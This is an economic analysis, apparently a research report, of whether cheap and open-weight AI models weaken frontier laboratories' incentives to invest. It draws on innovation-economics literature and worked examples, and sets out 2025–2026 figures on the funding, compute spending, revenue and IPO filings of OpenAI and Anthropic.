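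A laboratory that already has a good model must decide whether a better one would earn back its cost. Suppose the laboratory could replace a model equal to a $1.2 billion training run with a $4.3 billion model. This would raise a year's revenue by $5.6 billion, for a gain of $1.2 billion after costs. The gain is the same whether today's free rival is equal to a $1 billion run or a far smaller one. But if the laboratory expects a free model equal to a $2.5 billion run halfway through the year, replacement adds only about $4.0 billion in revenue, less than it costs. An expected free model can therefore stop a training run that would still be profitable against the existing free model.

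### Which assumptions matter most

If customers were identical and all kept buying at a lower price, free rivals wouldn't change the size of the most profitable training run. But real customers differ, and some leave. Zhang and colleagues estimate a model of demand in which a better rival also reduces what a laboratory gains from improving its own model. An improvement raises sales by some percentage, so it brings in less money when sales are smaller. With prices held fixed, this effect holds for any model version with less than about 68% of all use, and the highest share in their data was 47%. On that evidence, free rivals make the most profitable run smaller even when they don't shorten the laboratory's lead.

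*The size of the market.* Doubling the number of customers exactly cancels the effect of halving the lead. With 200 million customers and a six-month lead, the best run again costs $4.3 billion and earns $2 billion, so Ball's remark about selling to the whole world matters as much as the one about the narrow window. A fast-growing market can also hide the harm done by shorter leads while the growth lasts.

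*The value of better models.* If each tenfold increase in training cost were worth $200 a year to a customer instead of $100, the best run with a one-year lead would cost $8.7 billion and earn about $10 billion while competing with the same free rival. A six-month lead would then be enough to make a run worthwhile. Nobody knows how much the value of future models will rise with training cost. Laboratories that expect AI to take over long and valuable jobs are in effect betting that it will rise steeply.

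The example assumes that serving a model is free. If the laboratory and the companies hosting the free model instead have the same serving costs, the laboratory can add those costs to its price and earn just as much as in the example. If its serving costs are lower than the hosts', it earns more.

The example assumes that only one laboratory is at the frontier. If another has a model that is nearly as good, customers will pay the leader only for its advantage over that model, however good the free models are. The example also assumes that rivals' plans are fixed, though a large training run may well change them.

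The laboratory in the example knows that its run will work. If the run could instead fail and earn nothing, a laboratory without a free rival should still spend $4.3 billion on it when the chance of success is at least 12%, because success brings in $36.4 billion. With the free rival and a one-year lead, the chance must be at least 68%. Cheap rivals could therefore discourage risky new approaches well before they discourage a larger version of something that already works.

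### From thinner margins to less investment

The example also assumes that the laboratory can always find $4.3 billion for a run that should earn $2 billion. If that were true, the lost $30 billion of profit would not matter for progress. Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects in July 2026 that it does matter, because strong open-weight models "massively reduce the margin potential" of closed laboratories. He said this leaves laboratories with less profit to invest in future models. It also makes investors expect the companies to be worth less in the long run, he said, so raising money becomes harder.

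When margins are thin, a small price cut can remove a large share of gross profit. By Sevilla and colleagues' figures for GPT-5, OpenAI had $6 billion of revenue and $4 billion of serving costs. If usage had stayed the same, cutting prices by one sixth would have reduced revenue to $5 billion and halved gross profit. At a 60% gross margin, the same cut would have reduced gross profit by only about 28%. Customers would probably have used more at the lower price, but serving the extra answers would also have cost money.

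The leading laboratories don't fund themselves from profits, however. OpenAI's $2 billion covered less than half of the $5 billion it had spent on research before GPT-5's release. Anthropic came much closer to covering its costs in 2026, but it still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months, according to Sacra. When gross profit falls, such a company must raise more outside money to maintain its research budget. The company's expected value is therefore the more important of Lambert's two routes.

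PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion required gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. At $400 billion of revenue, a 45% margin gives a gross profit of $180 billion, and a 30% margin gives $120 billion. If investors valued each dollar of gross profit the same in both cases, the thinner margin would reduce the company's value by a third, to about $640 billion. Anthropic would then raise about $32 billion, instead of $48 billion, by selling new shares equal to 5% of its value. It would have about $16 billion less for training but could still pay for very large runs.

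Lambert reached a similar judgement but gave no numbers. He expected the two effects to delay the most transformative AI, but did not think they would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from ranking among the world's most valuable companies.

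## How rivalry changes the incentive to invest

A laboratory deciding whether to pay for a better model has to compare two futures. In one it sells the new model, and in the other it goes on selling the old one:

incentive to invest = profit with the new model − profit with the old model

Cheap rivals reduce a laboratory's profit whether it moves ahead or stands still. They discourage investment if they reduce profit more for a laboratory that has moved ahead than for one that has stood still, and encourage it if the reverse is true.

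Economists have long disagreed about whether competition more often encourages or discourages innovation. As Goettler and Gordon recount in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that concentrated industries innovate more, and Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that they innovate less. A 1989 survey called the evidence "inconclusive".

### Imitation and monopoly

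Arrow's work contains an argument for each side. One is that ideas are easy to copy, so an inventor keeps only part of what an invention is worth. Economists call this share appropriability. Suppose a new model would be worth $10 billion to the world and cost $3 billion to train. A laboratory that could keep 40% of the value would earn $4 billion, so it would go ahead. If imitators reduced its share to 25%, it could expect only $2.5 billion and would drop the project, even though the model would have produced a net gain of $7 billion for the world. AI is especially exposed to this problem. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other kinds.

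This theory underlies Ball's claim, but it can also be used to support copying. *Position* (2025) uses the same argument from Arrow to call for policies that spread knowledge, and proposes requiring laboratories to publish a small open model alongside each frontier model. Once a model exists, more people benefit if others can copy it. But a laboratory that expects its next model to be copied too has less reason to invest in building it.

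Arrow's other argument favours competition. Suppose a new model would earn $8 billion. A monopolist that already earns $5 billion from its old model gains only $3 billion by replacing it, while a newcomer gains the full $8 billion. If competition reduced the old model's profit to $1 billion, the company would gain $7 billion by replacing it, provided the new model could still earn $8 billion.

Mitsuru Igami (2017) measured this reluctance in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, a study of hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. The industry was then moving from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, and newcomers switched faster than established firms. Igami estimated a model in which firms weighed the sales of old drives they would lose, the advantage of moving before their rivals, and the cost of developing the new drive. Established firms had lower costs than newcomers and strong reasons to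 move first, but their reluctance to take sales from their own products explained at least 57% of the difference in innovation between the two groups.

A frontier model soon loses its market share whether or not its developer replaces it, so AI laboratories have less to lose by releasing a new one. Competition has already removed most of the reluctance to replace existing products that Igami found.

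### Escaping a rival or giving up

Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues (2005) combined the two effects in *Competition and Innovation*. In their theory, two firms are either level in technology or one step apart. Competition is weak if level firms can cooperate to keep prices high, and strong if they can't.

Strong competition leaves firms with equally good technology little profit, so each has more to gain by pulling ahead. Economists call this the escape-competition effect. But a firm that has fallen behind will earn only those low profits when it catches up, so it invests less.

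The balance depends on how often firms are level. When competition is weak, laggards catch up quickly and level firms have little incentive to pull ahead. Firms are therefore level much of the time, and a little more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already strong, one firm is usually ahead and the other has little reason to chase it, so more competition slows innovation. A graph of innovation against competition therefore looks like an upside-down U.

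A simplified version of the theory, with invented numbers, shows the pattern. A leader earns $100 million a year and a laggard earns nothing. Each firm averages one advance a year for every $100 million that an advance would add to its yearly profit. A laggard also makes half an advance a year by copying. In this theory a leader never extends its lead, so the frontier moves only when two firms are level and one pulls ahead.

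| Profit of each level firm | Advances a year by each level firm | Advances a year by a laggard | Time spent level | Frontier advances a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| $40 million | 0.6 | 0.9 | 43% | 0.51 |
| $20 million | 0.8 | 0.7 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.40 |

Aghion and colleagues compared profit margins with patents in British industries. Goettler and Gordon describe the results as suggestive evidence of an inverted-U relationship between the two.

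*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris, Howitt and colleagues, 2001) found that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, because it brings firms level more often and makes them compete for the lead. It also found that too much imitation slows growth.

### Intel with and without AMD

Goettler and Gordon studied the personal computer processor industry. Intel and AMD sold about 95% of these processors, and AMD's were worse than Intel's until about 2000. The researchers collected quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 on prices, quality, costs, sales and research spending. They built a model in which the two firms choose prices and investment, buyers choose when to upgrade, and a firm that is behind can advance more easily. They estimated the preferences and research costs that best reproduced the data, then used these estimates to simulate the industry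 under other conditions.

| Simulated industry | Investment per quarter | Advances of the best chip per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $830 million | 0.599 |
| Intel alone | $1,672 million | 0.624 |
| Planner acting for everyone | $6,672 million | 0.869 |

Without AMD, the best chip would have improved 4.2% faster, but buyers would have been about $12 billion a year worse off because prices would have been 50% higher. When the researchers replaced AMD with a stronger rival, a second Intel, the rate of innovation fell further, to 0.501, because intense price competition reduced the return on investment.

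These results support Ball, but competition slowed progress much less than it reduced spending. Without AMD, Intel would have invested twice as much as the two companies did together, but advanced only 4.2% faster. This is partly because extra research spending produced less and less progress, and partly because AMD could advance cheaply when it was behind.

The result also depends on how long the product lasts. Processors last for years, so even without AMD, Intel would have had to compete with its own old chips. People would have upgraded only for something much better, and with no rival, Intel could have charged a high price for it. Most AI customers pay for each answer and own nothing that lasts, so a laboratory with no rivals would face less of this pressure. Open weights are an exception, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it.

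The AI market is also growing quickly. Goettler and Gordon found that if new buyers had arrived fast enough, Intel would have innovated less without AMD than with it. Rivalry also did more for innovation when buyers cared a lot about quality and little about price, as OpenRouter's customers seemed to. In a version of the model for goods that don't last, closer competition made leaders and evenly matched firms innovate faster, but made laggards innovate more slowly. So the case for rivalry is probably stronger in AI than in processors.

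AMD, though, spent 20% of its revenue on research, against Intel's 11%, so it was not a low-cost imitator. The simulations closest to the argument about followers use two equally able firms and vary the spillover, meaning how much easier it is for the firm behind to advance.

With the spillover at the level estimated for Intel and AMD, being ahead was worth about $75 billion more than being behind. The firms took turns in the lead, and neither competed very hard for it. With no spillover, the difference was over $300 billion. The firms competed fiercely at first, but the loser eventually gave up and the winner then slowed down. Innovation over the whole simulation was 13% lower with no spillover than with the estimated spillover. Innovation was highest when the spillover was 40% of the estimate, at about 39% above the rate with the full spillover and 11% above a monopolist's rate.

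In this model, the frontier advances fastest when followers stay close enough to threaten the leader but find it fairly hard to copy. No comparable estimate exists for AI, so nobody knows whether copying in AI is easier or harder than would be best for progress.

Goettler and Gordon also simulated shutting AMD out of part of the market. Innovation was highest when AMD could not sell to half the market, but it was only 4.8% higher than when AMD could sell to everyone. If AI worked the same way, keeping Chinese models out of some American industries would do little to speed up progress.

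### Where the AI laboratories stand

The leading laboratories are nearly level. Zhang and colleagues found that even Anthropic, usually the highest earner on OpenRouter, typically released a frontier model only a week after a rival did. They also estimate that pulling ahead brings a large gain in market share. If three equal laboratories each have 27% of the market, one that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead in capability increases its share to 46%, and one that falls as far behind drops to 14%. When rivals are this close and the reward for leading is this large, firms invest to get ahead of each other.

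Followers have kept pressure on leaders for longer than the theory predicts. In the researchers' calculations, a laboratory 0.3 standard deviations behind invests almost nothing, but the best open-weight model was 0.39 behind in spring 2026, and new competitors to it kept appearing. Followers have persisted because catching up costs less than leading, which the calculations leave out, and because some have backers who want more than profit.

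How a leader should respond to that pressure depends on what it stands to lose. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical paper on competition between AI companies, divides the gain from investing into two parts:

gain = share after investing × value of newly possible work + share gained by investing × value of work AI can already do

The paper calls the second part rent shifting. It is largely business stealing, in which one firm gains only at its rival's expense.

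For example, suppose AI already does work worth $10 billion a year and a new model would add $2 billion. A firm has 50% of the market when it is level with its only rival, 73% when one step ahead and 88% when two steps ahead. The table shows the extra revenue, in billions of dollars, from investing in one more step.

| The firm's position now | Rival stands still | Rival also advances one step |
|---|---|---|
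| One step ahead | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Level | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| One step behind | 3.3 | 2.0 |

A rival's progress gives the firm in front more reason to invest, because it would lose its lead by standing still. The leader would pay $3.5 billion for the step only if its rival was advancing. A firm that is level or behind has less reason to invest when its rival advances.

A rival can weaken even the leader's incentive to invest if the new work is valuable enough. In this example, when the new work is worth more than about $5.4 billion, the prospect of sharing it with the rival outweighs the old revenue the leader would protect. So a follower could encourage a leader to make routine improvements but discourage it from attempting a breakthrough. The example also holds prices constant, and a follower that forces prices down reduces the gain in every row.

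A follower's investment doesn't make up for what a leader stops spending. *The Task Frontier Race* points out that a follower can profit from catching up without improving the best available AI. Lower prices and wider access may still make the follower's work worthwhile, but they are part of diffusion, the spread of existing capabilities.

Followers may also change what leaders invest in. The paper predicts that cheap models will compete best on tasks such as coding, where software can test the result and try again. Better models should keep their advantage on tasks such as deciding medical doses, where mistakes do harm before anyone can correct them. A leader that wants to protect its profits from followers therefore has a reason to spend more on reliability.

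The evidence of 2026 suggests that AI was still on the side of the inverted U where rivalry encourages leaders to invest. Followers had pushed down prices mostly for models below the frontier, so a laboratory that stopped improving would soon have had only those cheaper models to sell. Rivalry will keep encouraging investment only while new models stay out of followers' reach long enough to be profitable. If leads become much shorter, followers will take the profit from new models as well, and rivalry will discourage investment, as Schumpeter argued.

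### Less than is best, and less than before

Investment can be lower than would be best for society even when cheap rivals have not reduced it. Ball compares investment with what laboratories would have invested without those rivals. Much of the economic research instead compares it with what an imaginary planner who weighed everyone's interests would invest.

A laboratory that improves its model takes profit from its rivals, and ignoring their loss leads it to invest more than the planner would. Its customers also receive a benefit that they don't pay for, and ignoring that leads it to invest less. Zhang and colleagues compare the two effects:

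profit taken from rivals / unpaid benefit to customers = (1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)

Here s is the laboratory's market share, 27%, and s₀ is the 19% share of free access and minor models. The ratio is 0.54 / 0.73, or about 0.74. When the laboratory wins new customers, about 74% of them come from rivals that lose profit and the rest come from free or minor models. Winning the second group takes no profit from rivals, so the benefit customers get without paying for it is larger than the profit rivals lose, and the laboratory invests too little. The researchers estimate that the planner would value a small improvement 17% more than the laboratory does.

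With other estimates of margins and of how customers respond to price, the ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89, always below one. The formula assumes that laboratories set the most profitable prices, given their rivals' prices, and that all rivals earn the same gross margin. DeepSeek's margin was only about 10%, so it loses very little profit when a rival takes one of its customers. That makes the true ratio lower and the shortfall in investment larger.

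The comparison leaves out what other developers learn from an improvement. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) measured such spillovers across American companies. A company tends to gain from the research of others that use similar technology and to lose from the research of others that sell to the same customers. The paper separated these effects by measuring the two kinds of closeness separately. The spillovers were larger, and the return on research to society was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it. If AI is similar, the planner's value for an improvement would exceed the laboratory's by far more than 17%.

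Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI could change the economy, represents the whole shortfall with one number, called the R&D wedge. The simulation normally assumes a planner who takes every benefit of research into account. The wedge divides the research investment that counts, by 8 unless the user chooses another value between 2 and 20. In simplified form,

growth of software efficiency ∝ (research investment / wedge)^0.14

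A wedge of 8 cuts effective investment by seven eighths but initially slows growth by only about 25%, so software efficiency grows by 52% a year instead of 70%. The slowdown is much smaller than the cut because the exponent is small, which means that extra research money brings steeply diminishing returns. If cheap rivals raised the wedge from 8 to 10, growth would be only about 3% slower.

That last figure is only an illustration, because *GATE* does not model competition between laboratories, and its user has to guess how rivals affect the wedge. The wedge also applies only to research on chips and software, so it does not directly reduce the spending on data centres that Ball was talking about.

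### What better open models change

Zhang and colleagues also calculate what happens when the gap between open-weight models and the frontier narrows by as much as it did between early 2024 and spring 2026. The share of the market outside the leading laboratories rises from 19% to 39%. A laboratory that improves its model then wins more of its new customers from free models, so less of the benefit comes at a rival's expense. The ratio of stolen profit to unpaid benefit drops from 0.74 to 0.51, and investment falls further short of what would be best.

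The same calculation gives a rough answer to Ball's question. The three laboratories' shares each fall from 27% to about 20%. If prices and the size of the market stay the same, the researchers' demand formula implies that a small improvement adds about 18% less profit, and a jump of 0.3 standard deviations adds about 12% less. Better open models therefore weaken the incentive in this calculation, but much less than if they took all the reward. Customers also gain the equivalent of 18% to 49% of yearly spending on paid models from the better open models.

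In OpenRouter's actual market, however, the share of free access and minor models fell after May 2025, and the ratio rose from 0.64 to 0.79. That share doesn't include customers who moved to DeepSeek's or Moonshot's paid models.

The researchers also tested whether the result holds when laboratories respond to one another. They simulated a game in which two laboratories decide each month whether to pay a fixed cost to release a model at the research frontier or keep selling the old one. The table compares the number of models each laboratory releases in a year with the number that a cartel of the two, or a planner, would choose.

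| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's yearly revenue | Cartel | Two rivals | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4 |

Rivalry makes the laboratories release more often than a cartel would, because each release takes customers from the other laboratory. The planner would release even more often. If customers are more sensitive to price than the main estimate suggests, the planner chooses fewer releases (six instead of twelve in the first row, and three instead of four in the second), but still more than the rivals do.

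When a release costs between 1% and 3% of revenue, the game has no stable solution in which each laboratory follows a fixed rule. The game supports the claim that rivalry brings models to customers sooner, but it cannot show whether rivalry makes the research frontier advance faster, because the frontier in the game advances at the same speed whatever the laboratories do.

### If leaders slow down

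Suppose that cheap rivals do persuade the leaders to invest less. The frontier then advances more slowly, and each model remains competitive for longer. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for how fast a model version loses its share of the market when rivals keep pace with the frontier:

yearly rate of loss = θ × (1 − share) × growth of the frontier

With θ at 2.74, a typical share of 1.6% and a frontier that grows by 1.03 standard deviations a year, a version's share decays at a rate of 2.78 a year, halving in three months. If the frontier grew half as fast, halving would take six months, and in a market of constant size the version would earn nearly twice as much over its life. Some training runs that had stopped being worthwhile would become profitable again, and some of the lost investment would return.

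When progress slows, each model earns revenue for longer before newer models replace it. This extra revenue limits the slowdown but doesn't cancel it, because newer models would replace it as quickly as before if the frontier returned to its old speed. Slower progress could also make the whole market grow more slowly, which would offset some of the extra revenue.

Followers would slow down too, to the extent that they depend on leaders for methods and for models to distil. But having less to copy would not put them further behind in months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader advances 12 points a year. A follower gains 4 points a year from its own research, plus 2 points a year from copying for every point it is behind. The gap settles at 4 points, or four months of the leader's progress. If the leader slows to 8 points a year, the gap settles at 2 points, or three months. If the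 follower did no research of its own, the gap would be six months at either speed.

If a leader slowed down, the competition it faces would therefore ease mostly because other leaders would release better models later. The more research followers do themselves, the less competition from them would ease.

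## How much capital has been raised and spent

Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, alarmed investors in American AI. AI companies raised and spent more after each one than before it. The table lists some of the largest share sales. The 2026 figures come from *Anthropic passes OpenAI to become the biggest AI startup in the world* (Tolomia, 2026) and *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026), except the last amount raised, which comes from Anthropic (2026).

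| Date | Event | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI sells shares privately | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | | |
| March 2025 | OpenAI sells shares privately | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI sells shares privately | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic sells shares privately | $65 billion | $965 billion |
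| June 2026 | SpaceX lists on the stock market | $85.7 billion | – |
| July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | | |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists on the stock market | $119.5 billion | about $1.5 trillion |

SpaceX belongs here because it owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. But it also builds rockets and satellites, so only part of its money goes to AI.

### After DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost $5.6 million. Some investors concluded that American companies were wasting their much larger budgets and that the industry might need fewer chips. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1%. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history.

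The biggest builders of data centres kept investing after Nvidia's shares fell. For 2025, Amazon planned roughly $105 billion of capital expenditure, Microsoft $80 billion, Alphabet $75 billion and Meta up to $65 billion, about $325 billion in total. Microsoft and Meta had announced their plans before the fall and kept to them, while Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs in early February. Plans made so soon after the fall are weak evidence, because companies order chips and buildings long in advance. The increases later in the year are stronger evidence. By the end of October, Alphabet had raised its figure to between $91 billion and $93 billion, and Meta to between $70 billion and $72 billion. Nvidia had more than recovered by then, and in July it had become the first company worth $4 trillion.

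The laboratories also kept spending. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to *OpenAI*, a PitchBook analysis (Rolfes, 2026). Its operating loss was close to $21 billion, but it used only about $8 billion of cash because most of the difference was non-cash costs. Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a newsletter on the company's accounts by the analyst Michael Parekh (2026). Its operating loss was about $8.1 billion, according to *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点* (陈, 2026).

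### The first half of 2026

Private investors put $217.7 billion into generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to S&P Global's *GenAI companies eye public markets after record private fundraises* (2026). Most of it went to a few developers, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic. Their two large rounds total $187 billion, or 86% of the investment if S&P Global counted both in full. It may not have, because Anthropic's accounts alone show $110.8 billion of financing in that half-year.

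Demand for Anthropic's shares exceeded supply. Tolomia reports that at least one institution was ready to invest up to $5 billion and could not get a meeting with the finance chief. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to about two and a half times that in May. The $65 billion May round included $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier, so at most $50 billion was newly committed.

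Some investment plans also shrank in the same months, all before K3. In autumn 2025, OpenAI cited about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments. By February, Rolfes writes, its figure was about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. The two figures may cover different periods, so the true cut could be smaller than it seems.

OpenAI also put off its stock-market listing. It filed confidentially on 8 June and had been preparing to sell shares as early as September. On 25 June, according to reports Rolfes cites, advisers told its managers they could list in 2026 at less than $1 trillion or wait until 2027 to try for $1 trillion. Sam Altman reportedly refused to go below that figure. SpaceX's shares had just fallen about a third from their peak, although they still traded above the offer price. Rolfes thinks OpenAI also wanted to avoid publishing its losses beside Anthropic's first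 profit. Rolfes's ranked reasons for the delay do not include cheap followers, and K3 did not yet exist.

Some people close to Anthropic were already worried about cheaper models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2 June 2026), an early investor called customers' growing attention to their Claude bills a risk worth monitoring. Matt Rogers, who runs the household-appliance company Mill, called the danger of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

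Meanwhile, capital expenditure kept growing. Melissa Otto, an analyst quoted by S&P Global, put the large technology companies' total at about $700 billion for 2026 and projected $850 billion for 2027. The total was about $80 billion in 2019. If Otto counted roughly the same companies, spending in 2026 was more than double the $325 billion that the four largest planned for 2025. The projection for 2027 implies much slower growth, about 21%. S&P Global published these figures a week after K3's launch, but they probably rest on plans that companies made before it.

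### After Kimi K3

Share prices reacted less to K3 than to R1. The Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4% the day after K3's launch, less than half its fall on the day of the R1 shock, and other worries were already pushing technology shares down.

Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter, or 48 cents for every dollar of revenue. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, who also estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. The increase shows that K3 did not make Anthropic's managers stop spending, but it doesn't show how they responded to K3, because the company had signed for some of its third-quarter compute before K3 appeared.

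Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts revenue for the quarter at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, when it had more than doubled. Mowshowitz mainly blames a period in which Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's, and mentions that usage may also dip in summer. According to Parekh, the valuation under discussion fell from $2 trillion to between $1.5 trillion and $1.7 trillion. If Mowshowitz is right about the cause, competition from OpenAI contributed more to that drop than cheap competing models did.

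The listing itself went well. Anthropic published its registration statement, the S-1, on 26 October and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) notes that this was above the range it had proposed. Inquisitr reports that the sale was the largest stock-market listing ever by initial proceeds. When it closed on 20 November, it had raised three separate sums:

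- $91.6 billion from the new shares that Anthropic sold to the public
- about $2 billion from shares that existing owners sold, none of which went to Anthropic
- $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven chip and cloud companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC

Anthropic therefore received about $117.6 billion before fees. By S&P Global's count, private generative AI companies raised only about $109 billion in total in 2025.

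At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was trading on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. OpenAI was still private, and Parekh expected it to list in 2027. OpenAI can wait for now because, as Rolfes points out, it raised $122 billion in March and expected to use up about $27 billion of cash in 2026. But it projects that it will use up $63 billion in 2027, and Rolfes estimates $85 billion for 2028, so a long delay would require much more money from private investors.

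### What Anthropic told investors about cheaper rivals

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the risks to its business. Anthropic's list takes up 94 of the 335 pages in its S-1, by Parekh's count. Lawyers tend to include anything that could later prompt a lawsuit, so a risk's presence on the list is a poor guide to how likely the company thinks it is.

Several of the risks match steps in Ball's argument. Anthropic said that outsiders had tried to distil and copy its models and might keep trying. It warned that this could make its products less distinctive and let competitors launch similar ones at lower cost, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). It also warned that it might have to cut token prices, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

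A price cut would be dangerous for Anthropic because it buys compute years ahead but sells most of its services from day to day. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, while Anthropic had promised cloud companies at least $475 billion. Kahn says Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that commit to spending a fixed minimum over several years.

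Few large customers seem to have left so far. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900% for Anthropic, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. The figure covers the period up to the filing's June accounts, before K3 came out.

K3 has since become easier for those customers to buy. 陈 reports that Amazon's cloud service began selling it to businesses on 18 September, alongside Claude. 陈 also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that cloud platforms brought in over 40% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter. Amazon had reason to stock a competitor even though it owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with chips and resells its models.

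The S-1 also contains support for the opposite view, that competition makes a lab invest more. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's central plan is to use its AI to improve the next generation of AI, and the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

### Revenue beside spending

Anthropic's compute costs have grown quickly, but its revenue grew much faster until mid-2026. The table combines the ratios in Huxiu's account with You's figures, Mowshowitz's third-quarter revenue, and the half-year total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

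| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $1.60 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $0.58 |

Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, between April and June. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year in its S-1, but nearly all of that came from an accounting rise in the value of its debt. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares, so the amount it owed them rose with its valuation. That increase required no cash payment, and Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

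Revenue also grew faster than most forecasters had expected. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. Expert forecasters had predicted $90 billion by the end of the year. Other figures give a slightly lower total of about $92 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $67 billion a year, and Rolfes put OpenAI's at about $25 billion in July.

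The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price and treats the platform's cut as a sales cost. OpenAI leaves such payments out of the revenue that Rolfes uses. To illustrate the effect, Rolfes reduces Anthropic's revenue by 30%, which would lower the combined total to about $72 billion.

Even $100 billion is only a seventh of the large technology companies' capital expenditure for 2026. This comparison overstates the gap, since data centres last for years and also serve many other customers, including companies that host open-weight models. But much of the spending still depends on future revenue.

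### Research costs and serving costs

Serving customers is the smaller part of Anthropic's compute bill. Kahn reports that it cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion. That is a gross margin of 85%, the same figure Palazzolo gives in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. PitchBook's estimate of the margin for the second quarter is far lower, at 44%.

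It is also far above the gross margin in the first half of 2025, which works out to only around 12%. Kahn says serving costs rose 135% over the following year, so they had been about $1 billion, on revenue of about $1.2 billion. Anthropic's margin rose even though followers improved a great deal over that year. These accounts stop just before K3's release, and price cuts since then may have lowered the margin.

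The 85% margin leaves out the share of revenue that cloud platforms keep for reselling Claude. Subtracting Rolfes's figure of 30% from revenue would lower the margin to about 79%. With that margin in Zhang and colleagues' payback calculation, a $1 billion model version in a market growing 2.7 times a year would still need only about $2.4 billion of annualised revenue at launch, compared with $3.1 billion at a 60% margin.

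Published figures for Anthropic's research costs conflict. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure used in research and development during the half-year. EconoTimes gives a smaller figure, $8.945 billion, for all compute and infrastructure, which must include research. Kahn's figure may be the whole research budget, including salaries. If the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers was all compute, about $6.5 billion of EconoTimes' total, or 73%, went to research, training and other uses.

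OpenAI's published figures are less detailed. It spent $34 billion in 2025, of which about $19 billion (56%) went to research. The other $15 billion included the cost of serving hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion for compute that year, but Rolfes does not say how much of this was for training and how much was for serving.

None of these figures separates final training runs from experiments, which take up most of both laboratories' research compute.

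### Cash and commitments

Anthropic has spent little of the money it has raised. By the end of June 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its customers had paid for much of its growth, and most of the financing had arrived within the previous six months. The 2026 funding rounds therefore show how much investors were willing to provide, but Anthropic had yet to spend most of that money on compute.

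Its commitments are much larger than its cash. Parekh and Mowshowitz both put them at about $800 billion, Kahn at up to $750 billion, and 陈 at $518 billion. The totals differ partly because only some include chip leases. The table lists some of the largest commitments, mostly from Parekh and Huxiu. Kahn reports a combined $389.9 billion or more for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The table's figure for SpaceX is that total minus the other three companies' cloud contracts.

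| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Google chips, leased through Broadcom | $161 billion |
| SpaceX | about $120 billion |
| Google's cloud service | $115 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion |
| Microsoft | $45 billion |

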